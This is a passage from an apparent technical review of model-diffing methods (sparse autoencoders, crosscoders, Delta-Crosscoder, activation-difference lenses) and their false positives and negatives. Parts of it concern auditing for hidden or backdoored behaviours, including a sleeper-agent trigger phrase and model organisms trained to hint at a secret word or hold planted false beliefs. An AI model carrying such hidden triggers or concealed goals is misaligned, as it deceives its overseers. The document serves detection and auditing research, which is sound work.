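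The subspace is still so large that some overlap between runs is guaranteed. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 59% of the squared length of any vector. The small loss of accuracy in moving from one run to another is better evidence than this overlap. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions also worked almost as well on other seeds as on the seed it was trained on.

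The researchers tested whether a shared subspace could cause the instability by building artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recognisable across runs. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, but the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

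Matching subspaces works as a control only for small groups of latents. A full dictionary has many more latents than the layer has dimensions, so it normally spans the whole space, including every direction in the other dictionary. Even a match between small groups can hide a real difference, because two models could use the same few dimensions for different features.

### Dictionaries of random networks

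A latent with a clear meaning seems more likely to be real, and researchers often measure clarity by scoring a language model's explanation of it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored explanations for latents from untrained transformers.

Researchers took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK dictionaries on the activations and scored 100 latents from each. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. As a further control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

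That control suggests that the high scores come from latents that respond to a single word, which are easy to explain. Even a random network receives the same vector each time a word occurs, so its activations still carry information about which word it was. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random models latents kept responding to only one or a few words.

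A high explanation score for an exclusive latent is thus evidence that it responds consistently to something in the text, not that fine-tuning created it. Reproducibility is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of cut-offs, although some latents still had high explanation scores. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same dictionary method on a randomly initialised copy of the model as an easy null comparison.

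### How size and sparsity change which latents exist

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents (43%) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one. If the dictionaries had come from two different models, a researcher could have listed all 657 as exclusive to one model.

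Many of these latents do describe something in the model. Adding them to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had left information out. One latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose twice as much as the larger one's. A difference between models based on such a latent would be spurious even though the feature is real.

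Other latents in a large dictionary rearrange what a small one already contains. In feature splitting, one general latent becomes several specific ones. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words starting with upper-case L and lower-case L. Leask and colleagues also describe the reverse, where latents merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A large one can use nine, one per combination, which is sparser because only one is active at a time.

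If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and equally long, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. At a cut-off of 0.7, all nine combined latents match a latent in the small dictionary. At 0.75 none do, so the two dictionaries seem to have nothing in common.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that responds to words starting with S. It did not activate on "short". A latent for "short" activated instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". When the researchers removed that component, the "short" latent no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

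Sparsity rewards this arrangement. Let f₀ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₁ the direction for everything else about "short", perpendicular and of length one. The two ways of representing the word reconstruct it equally well:

| Representation of "short" | Active latents | L1 cost, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for f₀ and f₁ | 2 | 2 |
| One latent with direction (f₀ + f₁)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

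The merged latent incurs a smaller L1 penalty and takes up fewer of the active latents that TopK allows. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four features. A dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present. In language models, absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it.

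Suppose two researchers study the same model, one with a small dictionary that has no absorption and one with a large, sparse dictionary. Both find a latent for "starts with S". In the artificial example, its decoder direction is the same in both dictionaries, so matching latents by direction shows no difference. But if the researchers compare the words that activate the latent, they will conclude that one model does not detect the first letter of "short", even though only the dictionaries differ. The best protection is to give both dictionaries the same size, sparsity and training data, and to repeat the comparison at several sizes.

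A crosscoder avoids the mismatch, but its size still affects which exclusive latents it contains. Using the same recipe doesn't remove seed dependence either. As Paulo and Belrose argue, absorption is probably not the main cause of seed dependence, because training longer and keeping fewer latents active both increase absorption but also made their dictionaries overlap more across seeds.

They also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, but later results are mixed. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, increasing dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

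### Dead latents

Dictionaries can contain many dead latents, which never activate. In Braun and colleagues' L1 dictionaries for layer 2 of GPT-2, about 41,000 of 46,080 latents were alive with a weak penalty, and about 18,000 were alive with a penalty five times as strong. The dead share rose from 11% to 61% even though the model was the same.

In a crosscoder, dead latents have decoder norms like any others, but those norms contain no information about the two models. The reason follows from the training rule. The gradient of the base model's reconstruction error with respect to a latent's direction dᵢᴬ is

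−2zᵢ(hᴬ − ĥᴬ),

which is zero whenever the strength zᵢ is zero. The L1 penalty is also multiplied by zᵢ, and the ReLU is flat below zero, so the encoder gets no signal either. A latent that has been dead from the start keeps the norms it began with. If both decoders start with equal norms, its relative norm is 0.5 and it counts as shared. A latent that dies later keeps roughly the norms it had at that moment.

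Suppose two crosscoders, each comparing a different pair of models, have 50,000 latents each, and 4% of the live latents in each are exclusive. If the first has no dead latents, it has 2,000 exclusive ones, or 4% of the dictionary. If 20,000 latents in the second are dead and look shared, it has 1,200 exclusive ones, or 2.4% of the dictionary. A researcher who divided by dictionary size would conclude that the second pair of models differs less.

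Many training recipes add an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues use a version that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In a crosscoder, this would pull the dead latents' norms towards the model with the larger remaining error, so some latents could look exclusive to that model because the dictionary fits it worse.

These effects on crosscoder labels are derived rather than measured, but Jedryszek and Crook measured how dead latents distort the fraction of latents that two seeds share. They added a penalty on the squared weights, which caused many latents to collapse. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the shared fraction was 12.5% of all latents but 22.5% of live ones. In two other settings, leaving out the latents they classed as not alive lowered the fraction, in one case from 4.9% to 2.9%, so counting dead latents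 can either lower or raise the shared fraction.

In Jedryszek and Crook's TopK dictionaries of a small language model, the same penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. It also left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive in the dictionary they examined most closely. Since 35% of 1,699 is about 600 latents and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, the number of reproducible latents rose much less than the shared fraction did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features.

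Dead latents can also create false agreement. If two dictionaries start from the same seed, latents that never move from their starting directions match perfectly. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers.

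The remedy is to leave out dead latents before computing any share, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* did before scoring how exclusive its latents were. Which latents this removes depends on how many tokens are checked and what text they come from. Braun and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on 500,000 tokens, while the crosscoder study used 10 million. A latent active on one token in a million would count as dead 61% of the time under the first rule and almost never under the second. A latent that responds only to a rare trigger phrase, like the tag in the sleeper agent experiment, looks dead on any sample without that phrase, so the filter would remove the difference an auditor is looking for.

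## Crosscoders redesigned to find differences, and their false positives, 2025 to 2026

BatchTopK removed most of the false exclusive latents that the L1 penalty had produced, but crosscoders still favoured shared latents and could miss small or rare differences. In the comparison of Gemma with its medical version, for example, the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled no latent exclusive. From mid-2025 researchers redesigned crosscoders to favour differences. The new designs miss fewer differences, but some list exclusive latents whether or not the models differ.

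### Training on the difference between activations

The simplest redesign drops the joint dictionary. Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's activation hᴬ from the chat model's activation hᴮ on every token and trained an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on the difference. A concept that both models represent with the same direction and strength cancels in the subtraction, so this difference SAE needs no latents for it.

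They judged it by how much of the output gap between the two Gemma 2 models it closed. The last two rows use only latents with a low Latent Scaling ratio, which means their directions are much weaker in the base model.

| What the researchers added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full reconstruction of the difference | 60% | 88% |
| Reconstruction error only | 60% | 30% |
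| Latents with a ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | over 40% |
| Latents with a ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | about 60% |

The difference SAE had many more latents below these thresholds, which could have explained its lead. So the researchers trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 37% and 55% of the gap with its most chat-specific latents, and 82% with all of them.

The crosscoder's training objective explains much of its deficit. If the difference between two activations is a tenth as long as the activations themselves, its squared length is only 1% of theirs. The Gemma crosscoder left 12% to 13% of the variance unexplained, so it could have missed a difference of that size entirely with almost no effect on its loss. A difference SAE, by contrast, is trained to reconstruct only the difference.

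Subtracting one model's activations from the other's introduces other errors. If the chat model's activations are 10% larger than the base model's but otherwise identical, the difference contains every concept at a tenth of its strength, and the dictionary lists ordinary concepts as changes. Rescaling the activations before subtracting prevents this. Subtraction also assumes that the two models share coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned version largely do. The rotated network in the introductory example does not share coordinates with the original, so their activations differ greatly on every input even though both networks compute the same function. Even an entry that reflects a real change is ambiguous, because a new concept, a stronger old concept and an old concept in a new context can all produce the same hᴮ − hᴬ.

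*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the same difference SAE design with a crosscoder in a search for hidden behaviours in a small language model, SmolLM2-360M. The crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, so any advantage of the difference SAE could come partly from the crosscoder having faults that BatchTopK corrects.

### Latents reserved for one model

Subtraction is impossible when the two models have layers of different widths. For such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken proposed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, published in February 2026. Before training, they divide the dictionary into a set E_A for model A, a set E_B for model B and a shared set S. The loss is

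‖hᴬ − Σ_{i∈E_A∪S} zᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − Σ_{i∈E_B∪S} zᵢdᵢᴮ‖²,

plus a small term that revives dead latents. Latents in E_A read only model A's activations and help reconstruct only those. Since model B's error never affects them, they cannot turn into shared latents, and shared concepts can't crowd them out of the dictionary.

Every latent in E_A therefore has a decoder norm of exactly zero in model B. The researcher sets this norm in advance, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder a norm near zero results from training and is some evidence of a difference, though fallible. The main DFC had 131,072 latents and reserved 5% for each model, so it would assign about 6,550 latents to each side even if the models were identical. Neither the norms nor the number of exclusive latents therefore indicates how much the models differ.

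Shared concepts can also end up in the reserved sets. BatchTopK discourages this, as it does Latent Decoupling. But if S is too small to hold all the concepts the models share, only the reserved latents can represent the rest.

### Recall and false positives in a toy model

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured both kinds of error with their toy model of 2,048 known concepts, in which each of two imaginary networks has 51 concepts that the other lacks. They applied a random linear map and a shift to the second network's concepts to imitate a different architecture. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

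The DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual for language models. It also had a higher false positive rate in most settings. Some false positives were shared concepts in a reserved set, and others were latents that matched no concept.

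Some false positives are unavoidable when a crosscoder reserves more latents for a network than the network has exclusive concepts. Suppose a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 5%, or 102 latents, for each network. If a network has only 51 exclusive concepts, half of its reserved latents must be duplicates, shared concepts or noise, even with perfect recovery. A smaller reserve would avoid this, but with real models nobody knows the right size in advance.

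Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that accepting more false positives to miss fewer real differences is worthwhile for safety auditing, because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many latents an auditor has time to check. Suppose two models have 50 real differences. One method lists 40 latents, of which 20 are real, and another lists 1,000, of which 40 are real. An auditor with time for 100 checks finds all 20 real entries on the short list, but only about four on the long one unless there is a good way to rank its entries. The argument also applies only to screening. If a researcher wants to report how many features two models do not share, each false positive inflates the count.

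### From thousands of exclusive latents to five

The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B shows how much screening a DFC needs.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Alive | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Alive and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged for review by a language model | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as differences with a clear effect on behaviour | 4 | 1 |

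Four of the final five latents are in Qwen and concern Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending abroad and alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The fifth is in Llama and concerns American exceptionalism. These are the clearest examples, so five out of 602 does not estimate the share of flagged latents that were real. But Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screen.

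Many of the flagged latents had near-duplicates in the other model's reserved set. Both sets contained latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers call these latents possible false positives, but also suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Duplicates would also appear if the shared set were full and common features had to be placed in both reserved sets. The researchers found no such counterparts for the ideological latents, which makes those more credible as real differences.

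Three training runs with different seeds produced latents on ten politically relevant topics, but only five of the topics appeared in more than one run. Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, and four topics, including American exceptionalism, appeared in two. A smaller DFC that reserved 1% for each model also found American exceptionalism. A topic missing from one run is not necessarily spurious, since training may have merged it into a broader latent. Still, a single run would have given a misleading picture of which narrow differences exist.

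Even a reproducible exclusive latent supports only a limited claim. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They point out that Llama may still represent the concept.

### The exclusivity score

Testing that claim requires a method that doesn't depend on the partition. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, a technique called stitching, and used it to carry a latent's direction from its own model into the other. They steered each model with its version of the direction while it answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus, an Anthropic language model, rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a latent whose effect does not transfer at all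 scores 5.

The researchers drew 500 latents from each category and kept those that were alive and interpretable and had a recognisable effect in their own model. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored at or near 5. The standard crosscoder's 500 most one-sided latents for each model split into two groups, and many scored 1. Shared latents from the two designs scored almost identically. These results are evidence that the partition changes what the reserved latents learn, although few of the standard crosscoder's latents would have counted as exclusive under a strict cut-off on the norms.

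A high score is much weaker evidence that a concept belongs to only one model. A random sample of Llama latents with a perfect 5 includes latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice. The Qwen sample includes latents for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. In a published example, one direction made Llama write about floating islands, while its converted version made Qwen repeat phrases about an unavailable user. The judge scored this as highly exclusive. A poor conversion would give the same result, so the score cannot distinguish a concept that Qwen lacks from one that the map failed to convert.

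The formula for the conversion may itself add to the failures. It includes the map's constant term, which is correct for a whole activation vector but not for a direction. A direction is a difference between two vectors, and there the constant cancels:

(Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y).

If the researchers' code follows the formula, every converted direction contains the same unrelated vector b, which would make latents look more exclusive than they are. In three of the five published examples, Qwen starts repeating phrases about "the user", whatever the latent's meaning. This error could explain the repetition, but so could strong steering, which often makes models repetitive. The contrast between the two designs is more reliable than the scores themselves, because any such error affects both designs.

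Another comparison of the designs was inconclusive. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trained 12 standard crosscoders and 36 DFCs. The two designs' average reconstruction errors agreed to three decimal places. Correct tool use in the first of two models rose by an average of 32.9 percentage points with standard crosscoders and 30.5 with DFCs. Unwanted spillover, the gain in the second model, averaged 8.9 points with standard crosscoders and 6.1 with DFCs. Less spillover would be consistent with better-separated features, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

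### Delta-Crosscoder

A DFC guarantees space for differences without requiring its latents to describe any. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues addressed this in *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026 and aimed at narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are smallest. They use 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and the remaining 80%, the set N, for everything else. To the usual reconstruction errors they add the term

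‖(hᴮ − hᴬ) − Σ_{i∈N} zᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²,

with a weight of 0.005. It rewards the latents in N for predicting how the fine-tuned model's activation differs from the base model's. Shared latents take no part in that prediction, so they cannot absorb the difference. They do get a larger activation budget, so that common features do not compete with rare changes.

The researchers also chose training text that emphasises the change. They sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain the new behaviour, even when the prompts are unrelated to it. By default they also included the fine-tuning data, but the method still found the relevant latents in the two cases where they left it out.

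The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Six were trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and misbehaved more broadly as a result. Two were trained to treat a false claim as true, for example that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. One hinted at the word "gold" without revealing it, and one developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three latents in N with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if at least one of these latents both controlled the behaviour when used for steering and activated on relevant text.

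Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten cases, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents per token succeeded on four. For the version with 200 active latents, the paper's results section lists five successes, but its discussion gives four. This discrepancy doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but with only ten cases, it changes that version's success rate by ten percentage points.

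Kassem and colleagues report "method-level false positive" rates of 0% for their method, Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for BatchTopK. These rates count the times a method failed to report a difference that the researchers had planted, which is a false negative. A false positive is a reported difference that does not exist. The figures are good evidence that Delta-Crosscoder misses fewer differences than the other two methods, but they do not measure how many spurious latents it reports.

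The study doesn't report a false positive rate, but its description of the top three latents allows a rough estimate. In most organisms only the highest-ranked latent was responsible for the behaviour, and the others had no systematic effect. If one or two of every three affected the behaviour, between a third and two-thirds of the selected latents had no effect that the researchers could detect. Some of these could still be real differences without a visible effect. The number of latents that affected the behaviour also depended on dictionary size, because a dictionary about six times as large split one or two relevant latents into about six.

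### A null comparison with identical models

Kassem and colleagues ran a null comparison, which is rare in this literature, by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms were all close to 0.5, between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents controlled behaviour under steering.

The result rules out gross errors, but identical models make an easy test. On the same text their activations are equal, so hᴮ − hᴬ is zero and the added loss term becomes

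‖Σ_{i∈N} zᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖².

Training can reduce this only by making the two decoders agree. The reconstruction errors also favor agreement, because both decoders must rebuild the same vector from the same strengths. The small remaining spread probably comes from different starting values and incomplete training. Dead latents would also be near 0.5.

Such a test could catch Latent Decoupling, which can occur under an L1 penalty even when the two models are identical. It would miss Complete Shrinkage, which produces a false exclusive latent only when a concept is stronger in one model than in the other. It also leaves out the small, diffuse changes that any further training makes. A harder null test would compare two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different seeds. Another would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary text, which differs from the original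 but has no planted behaviour to find.

The margin matters because the real effects are also small. For one organism, the paper reports a most extreme relative norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, and calls it comparable to the values in the main experiments. At 0.525, the latent's direction is about 10% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, compared with 2% at 0.506, the top of the null range. Every cut-off in earlier crosscoder studies would class both latents as shared. The steering results are consistent with this, because the same directions often produced the planted behaviour in the base model too. These latents mark concepts that fine-tuning strengthened or made easier to trigger, and a harmless fine-tune might well lengthen some direction by 10%.

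Ranking by norm also ignores changes in direction, which are part of what the added loss rewards. If fine-tuning rotates a vector of length one until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.9, dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ has a length of 0.45, but the relative norm stays at 0.5. A latent could therefore account for much of the change without ranking in the top three.

Some studies let the data determine the cut-off. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a mixture of bell curves to the relative norms to separate base-only, shared and aligned-only features. The cut-off then adapts to differences in scale between experiments. But a mixture with three components can divide any set of values into three groups, including the narrow range from 0.492 to 0.506 that identical models produced. Running the same fit on a null comparison would show how many features it wrongly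 classifies as exclusive.

### A dense model and a mixture of experts

Models trained separately from scratch are harder to compare because they do not share coordinates. A comparison by Chaudhari and colleagues, published in March 2026, shows that many artifacts can affect a single result. They trained two five-layer language models on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was an ordinary dense network and the other a mixture of experts with the same number of active parameters. Their final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It classed 18,940 latents as shared and assigned more than three times as many exclusive latents to the dense model as to the mixture of experts.

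The researchers concluded that the method overestimates what the models share, since many shared latents in their first crosscoder had nearly unrelated directions in the two models. But even the same concept will usually have unrelated directions in models that lack common coordinates. A better test would be whether such a latent responds to the same kind of text when each model is read separately.

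Crosscoders can merge unrelated features. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a variant that replaces single latents with small groups, or blocks, and switches each block on or off as a whole. On artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, the variant often put a feature of model A and an unrelated feature of model B into the same block, which then looked shared. A block has several internal coordinates, so it can represent both features without mixing them up, using one block instead of two. The paper describes the problem as specific to blocks. An ordinary latent has only one strength per token, so merging two features would help only if they tend to occur on the same tokens.

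The remedy that Chaudhari and colleagues chose, designated shared latents with one common direction in both models, may have created another artifact. Suppose a concept has direction u in the dense model and v in the mixture of experts, both of length one and perpendicular. The best common direction is (u + v)/2, and it leaves a remainder in each model:

u − (u + v)/2 = (u − v)/2 and v − (u + v)/2 = (v − u)/2.

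The remainders are equally long and point in exactly opposite directions. An ordinary latent that fills them in would have a relative norm of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of −1. Chaudhari and colleagues found latents classed as shared whose directions were exactly opposite. The calculation shows that a single concept with two ordinary directions is enough to produce such latents, but it doesn't prove that the ones they found arose this way.

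The unequal counts have several possible explanations besides a real difference, including a mismatch in activation scale. The study doesn't describe rescaling the two models' activations to the same size. If the dense model's activations were 30% larger, a latent whose norm in the mixture of experts is truly 75% of its norm in the dense model would appear to have only 58%. It would then fall below the study's cut-off of 0.7 and count as exclusive to the dense model. Conversely, some latents that are really exclusive to the mixture of experts would count as shared.

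Competition for dictionary space could also explain why the latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were few but unusually active. The model might have many rare features of its own, each tied to one expert, and a crosscoder short of space would leave most of them out or pack several into one latent. The study did not examine what the latents respond to, which could help show whether the model has many such features or only a few.

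A suitable null would be the number of exclusive latents the same crosscoder finds when comparing the dense model with a second dense model trained from another seed. Only an excess over that number could reflect the architecture.

### Distillation and the correction for width

By September 2026 researchers were also using crosscoders to argue that training had added nothing. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues studied a method in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three models at once (the student before and after distillation, and the teacher) and calculated each model's share of each latent's decoder norms.

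In two of Yu and colleagues' three settings, the teacher's layers had 3,584 units and the student's had 1,536. They measured each direction by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, which grows with width. A direction of length one spread evenly over n coordinates has a sum of √n, or about 60 in the teacher and 39 in the student. Without a correction, the teacher's share of a latent that all three models use equally would be 0.43 instead of 0.33. Yu and colleagues divide each sum by √n, which restores 0.33. The correction is exact only for directions spread in the same way in both models. If a direction were confined to a single coordinate, its sum would not grow with width, and dividing by √n would lower the teacher's share to 0.25. Measuring directions by their ordinary length instead of this sum would avoid the problem.

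They also identified a way to create spurious differences by reading a crosscoder incorrectly. It seems natural to find out which latents a model uses by feeding its activation through its own part of the encoder and leaving the other inputs empty. Suppose a latent's encoder weights are e + r for the student before distillation and e − r for the student after it. If both activations equal h, the joint encoder computes

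(e + r)·h + (e − r)·h = 2e·h,

so r has no effect. Training therefore hardly changes r, and it stays close to its random starting value. Read separately, the two students get (e + r)·h and (e − r)·h, which differ even though the activations are identical.

In these crosscoders, the two students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, but the random part of a separate reading was at least as large as the part that training determined. Yu and colleagues instead put one student's activation into both student inputs and keep the teacher's input fixed, which cancels the random part. Only 27% to 34% of the latents active under either reading were active under both.

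With this corrected reading, distillation appeared to change very little. No latent that was active at least ten times in one version of the student was never active in the other, and more than 98% of the frequently used latents changed in frequency by less than 20%. No latent had more than half of its norm in the student after distillation. Of the 32,768 latents, 42 had more than half of their norm in one of the two wider teachers and 30 in the other. On these latents, the student's share was 0.19 both before and after distillation.

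That last comparison could not have detected a feature that passed fully from teacher to student. The crosscoder was trained on the student after distillation, so such a feature would be divided between that student and the teacher and would not be among the 42 or 30. The two students' matching distributions of shares over all latents are better evidence.

The crosscoder's preference for shared latents can also hide a real difference. The difference between the two students' activations was 7% to 12% of the activations' length, or about 0.5% to 1.4% of their squared length, while the crosscoders left 18% to 19% of the students' variance unexplained. The dictionary could therefore miss a small new feature entirely. The study supports the claim that the features the crosscoder did capture stayed almost the same, but it used only one training seed for the crosscoders and did not train a difference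 SAE on the two students, which would be a more sensitive test.

Yu and colleagues found no features specific to their model after a warm-up with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. This conflicts with an earlier result. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared a base model with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. It reported many features specific to the supervised version and far fewer specific to the reinforcement learning version. Yu and colleagues point out that their student imitated its future teacher on familiar mathematics problems, whereas the earlier study used solutions by a separate, stronger model. Their warm-up also used only 704 examples. Both results may therefore be correct, but the studies trained different crosscoders on different models. Training crosscoders with the same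 recipe on both kinds of supervised fine-tuning, and applying Latent Scaling to the features labeled exclusive, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the training data.

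## Testing reported differences against behaviour and known changes, 2025 to 2026

Retraining a dictionary, rescaling its latents and shuffling its inputs all test a comparison using only its own dictionary and data. Apart from the output-gap test on Gemma 2, few of the controls described so far use outside evidence. Researchers can also plant a change and see whether a method finds it, use reported differences to predict new outputs, intervene on the activations, or join the two networks and see whether the combined network still works.

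### Models with a planted change

Researchers can test a comparison method on a model organism because they chose what to train into it, so they know what differences the method should find. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that many model organisms make this test too easy.

They compared 33 organisms, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, with the models they came from. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six hinted at a secret word and one preferred cats. The researchers ran each pair on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the training. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

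δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼᴮ − hⱼᴬ),

where A is the original model and B the fine-tuned one. Their name for this vector and the tools for reading it is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). One tool inserts the vector into a prompt and records which words the model then predicts. Another adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. For the cat organism, the first gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among its top ten words. The second turned a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist into text about "a cozy cat coffee".

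To score the method, the researchers gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required only the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Organisms with a grade of 2 or more | Organisms with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
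| ADL results and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

Averaging works this well only because narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction on almost every text. Suppose this shift has length 1 and each text also adds its own change of length 10 in an unrelated direction. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks these text-specific changes to about 0.1 and leaves the shift at 1. Averaging would also mostly remove a change that appears only in certain conversations.

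The researchers think the shift is a form of overfitting. All the training documents share a topic, so the model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time. In three models, they replaced the part of the activations along δ̄ⱼ with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three, while predictions of ordinary web text improved in two.

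Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 texts to 40,000 false-fact documents made them much fainter, and adding 40,000 lowered the agent's average grade to 2 or below. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less of a change to find. The beliefs weakened much less in the other two models.

Ordinary fine-tuning resembles the mixed data more than the narrow data. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and training on a specialist domain left a partial one. The trace of narrow training stayed readable even when the researchers compared five false-fact organisms with the base model, which added all the chat training to the difference. A method that succeeds on such organisms may therefore fail on a normal model update.

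This limits what the perfect score of *Delta-Crosscoder* can show, since its ten organisms are of the same four kinds. Its grades were comparable to the best published ADL grades, except on the cat organism, where ADL did better. ADL's agent also had the advantage of being able to question the models. Still, if a plain average does about as well as a trained dictionary, these organisms can't show whether the dictionary would find subtler changes. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens, also argues that existing methods need too much computation or struggle with more complex fine-tuning. It reports success on harder cases where earlier methods failed.

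A planted change can reveal that a method misses a certain kind of difference. It is less useful for counting spurious entries, because fine-tuning also has unplanned side effects, and an entry unrelated to the planted behaviour may describe one of them. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) suggests a different baseline for ordinary fine-tuning. It repeats the post-training with new seeds and requires the difference between the base and post-trained models to exceed the variation between runs. Like retraining dictionaries, this rules out only errors that vary from run to run.

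### Predicting unseen outputs

If a reported difference affects what the models write, it should predict their answers to new prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to compare two methods. In the first, a language model reads pairs of answers and lists how they differ. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

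The second method runs the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents that are active more often on one model's answers. A language model then describes these latents. The method therefore analyses the text of the answers, not the internal activations of the models being compared. The study can't show whether access to those activations helps.

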